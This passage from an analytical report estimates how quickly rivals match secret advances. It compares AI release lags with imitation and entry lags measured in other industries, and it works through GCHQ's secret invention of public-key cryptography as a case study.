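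Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to apply it. The finding that most past efficiency gains depended on scale strengthens this point, since a poorly equipped thief might gain less from the same secret than a well-equipped one, even if both fully understood the method. The poorly equipped thief could still sell the secret to someone with more chips.

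An average rate of progress is also a poor guide to any one secret. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have used it to improve every later model, whereas stolen model weights give the thief only one model.

How long a stolen secret benefits a rival depends on what RAND calls the secret's shelf life, which is partly the time until someone else makes the same discovery. Shelf life can range from weeks to years, and it can shrink suddenly when the owner announces its result. If OpenAI's method for reasoning models already worked when the Q* reports appeared in November 2023, a rival that stole it then might have gained most of a year. If Anthropic really did rebuild the method within two weeks of the o1 announcement, stealing it that day would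 have saved Anthropic at most two weeks.

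## Lags measured in other industries and in declassified research

AI release lags of four to seven months are shorter than those in most other industries, where economists have measured lags of several years. But the industrial studies measure different things, including how fast information leaks, how long an imitation takes to develop, and how soon a competitor starts selling, and they rarely record when anyone first had a working result. Better dates are available for a major discovery that a British intelligence agency made in secret and disclosed more than 20 years later.

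### How fast companies learn and copy

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

These figures show how soon a rival gets a hint. They don't measure release lags or development lags, because a rival that knows how a product works may still need years to make one. The nearest equivalent in AI is the time between OpenAI's decision to work on reasoning models and the Q* reports of November 2023, but outsiders don't know when OpenAI made that decision.

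In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield also summarises his 1981 study of imitation with Schwartz and Wagner. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the researchers used the innovating firm's detailed estimates. On average, imitation took about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much. The times varied widely, and for about half of the products imitation took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time.

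Imitation time in this study runs from the start of the imitator's own research to the day its product goes on sale. Cottier's figure of 78 days for Meta's OPT-175B is similar, but it ends when training ends. Neither measurement includes the time before the imitator starts, which made up most of Meta's 23-month release lag.

Suppose the innovator takes T months from the start of research to the first sale, and the imitator starts s months later and takes 0.7T. Then

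release lag = s + 0.7T − T = s − 0.3T

If an innovator takes a hypothetical 36 months from starting research to selling a product, an imitator that waits for the product to go on sale will be 25 months behind. An imitator that starts after 15 months, when news of the development decision typically leaks, will be about four months behind. The second estimate treats that decision as the start of the innovator's research, so it probably understates the lag slightly. Even so, a manufacturer that acted on early information could have matched a rival about as quickly as AI developers do now.

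For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator's long experience had given it know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

The 1981 study also found that rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction, a figure that resembles a release lag. Firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

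### From first sale to first competitor

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time from a new product's first sale to the arrival of competitors. Across 46 major product innovations, the average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. This is a release lag with a lenient rule for a match, because it ends when competitors enter the market, whether or not their products are as good.

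Over that period the lag halved roughly every 23 years. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would now be nine or ten months. This estimate is very rough because it extends a trend between two averages by fifty years, but it suggests that a lag of months would be at least partly in line with the earlier decline.

The 3.4-year average is also a poor comparison for the four-month lag between open and closed AI models. Agarwal and Gort studied new kinds of product, while the AI figure mostly concerns improvements to a product that many companies already sell. GPT-3 is a better comparison, and customers waited 14 or 15 months for a second supplier to offer a model about as good. That makes AI about three times as fast as the industrial average, rather than the ten times implied by the four-month figure.

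*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag before one firm's work cites another's averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. This citation lag resembles a release lag, such as the 18 months between the GPT-3 and Gopher papers, but a firm can cite a paper without matching its result.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second, private key to decrypt it. The method now protects online banking and much other internet traffic.

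James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, was the first to have the idea of public-key cryptography, which he called non-secret encryption. His January 1970 paper, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, proved that such a system could exist. The proof used look-up tables far too large to build, and Ellis said he had not shown that a practical version was possible. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem for the next three years without useful results, according to Cocks (2008) in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*.

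Clifford Cocks himself found the first practical method. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated November 20, has the recipient choose two large prime numbers, P and Q, and send out their product, N. The sender encrypts a message M by calculating

C = M^N mod N

which is the remainder after dividing M^N by N. The recipient can recover M by using P and Q, but an eavesdropper would have to work them out from N, which takes far too long if the primes are large enough. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described a slightly more general method, now called RSA, in a technical memo dated April 4, 1977. They raise M to a power e that the recipient can choose, so Cocks's version is the special case in which e equals N.

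Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Both know a number x and a large modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other picks b and sends x^b mod q. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, which gives both x^(ab) mod q. Diffie (1988) recalls in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that Martin Hellman, his collaborator at Stanford, thought of the same exchange in May 1976.

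| Idea | GCHQ | Public researchers | Development lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975 | 64 months |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 20, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, by April 4, 1977 | about 40 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Hellman, May 1976 | 18 to 20 months |

GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's report to a practical method of encryption. The public researchers took 23 months to get from Diffie's idea to RSA, probably in part because they could read one another's work. Rivest told Communications of the ACM that Diffie and Hellman's paper had stimulated his own. The 40-month lag for RSA therefore doesn't show how long the MIT group would have needed without a hint. The 64-month lag between Ellis's report and Diffie's idea comes closer to measuring the time needed for an independent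 discovery, because GCHQ had announced nothing.

#### How firm the dates are

The lag for the general idea depends on what counts as a result. Ellis had only a proof that a solution existed. If Cocks's method counts as GCHQ's first working result, the lag could be about a year, because in autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. In Merkle's scheme, one person sends a million small puzzles, each containing a key, and the other solves one at random. An eavesdropper would have to solve about half a million to find the same key. Diffie considered this advantage small by cryptographic standards but enough for some purposes.

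Williamson's date is less well documented. He first wrote down the exchange on August 10, 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), about three months after Hellman had found it. Going by the documents alone, the public researchers were first. The autumn 1974 date comes from slides Cocks made 34 years later, though Ellis also wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. Williamson blamed part of the delay on doubts about the whole theory, since he couldn't prove that his method was secure. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes an earlier scheme of his that used similar mathematics but needed three transmissions. If that scheme counts as the first working version, the lag is 28 months.

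Later institutional accounts are less reliable. ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography* dates Cocks's solution to 1974 and Williamson's to 1975, but dated notes show both men had a working method earlier. The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, credits Ellis with the factoring system that Cocks invented. According to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016), GCHQ declassified Ellis's original report only in March 2016.

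#### The view from 1980

An outsider in 1980 would have seen Diffie and Hellman's preprints of December 1975, their published papers of 1976, and RSA in 1977. GCHQ had published nothing, so an outsider judging by release dates would have put it at least four years behind Stanford, with the gap still growing. GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, making the release lag for the general idea 22 years.

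The earlier formula gives the right answer once the holding times are available. Stanford is developer A, because it went public first, and GCHQ is B. Counting from the December 1975 preprints, the release lag is 264 months. Stanford had held the idea for seven months, and GCHQ for 335. The development lag, in months, is

264 + 7 − 335 = −64

The result is negative because GCHQ had the idea first.

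GCHQ had some of the ideas of public-key cryptography first, but its lead was between one and a half and five and a half years, and it did not lead in everything. Ellis says that nobody in the secret community anticipated Merkle and Hellman's encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about finding numbers that add up to a given total. Hellman recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that colleagues thought he was crazy to enter the field and doubted he could find anything new, because the NSA had had an enormous budget for decades.

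The public researchers also seem to have been first with digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says the idea never occurred to the British. Cocks's slides support this, since in them he credits Diffie and Hellman's first paper with showing Ellis how to solve the authentication problem. An outsider in 1980 could therefore have been wrong either by trusting the release dates or by assuming the agencies already knew everything.

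### How well these lags apply to AI

Other industries are slower partly because they have to build factories and get approval for their products. Mansfield's imitation costs include pilot plants, equipment and the start of manufacturing, and his sample includes prescription drugs, which need clinical trials before they go on sale. An AI developer that already has enough chips can train a model in weeks or months and release it online the day it is ready. The time a rival takes to learn how to make a product may therefore differ less between AI and other industries than the total lags do. But developers without chips face a similar delay, as EleutherAI did while it waited for CoreWeave's cluster.

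AI developers also buy chips from the same few suppliers, rent computing power from some of the same cloud companies, and hire one another's staff. This should help methods spread faster than they did among the firms in Mansfield's survey, though these studies can't show how much faster. GCHQ's cryptographers worked in a closed community and could not publish their findings or discuss them with researchers at Stanford.

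GCHQ didn't build products based on its discovery, either. Cocks says that the technology of the 1970s wasn't good enough, and Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key. Rivals had no product to examine and no evidence that the method was possible. An AI company that sells access to a model gives its rivals a product to study and shows them that it can be built, so the GCHQ case is a better guide to methods and models that a company uses only in-house. Even for those, five years is probably too high an estimate of the lag, because many well-funded laboratories now work on similar problems, while few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s.

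However, agencies and companies have less reason to disclose a secret discovery that no outsider has repeated. Declassified cases may therefore have shorter lags than discoveries that are still secret.
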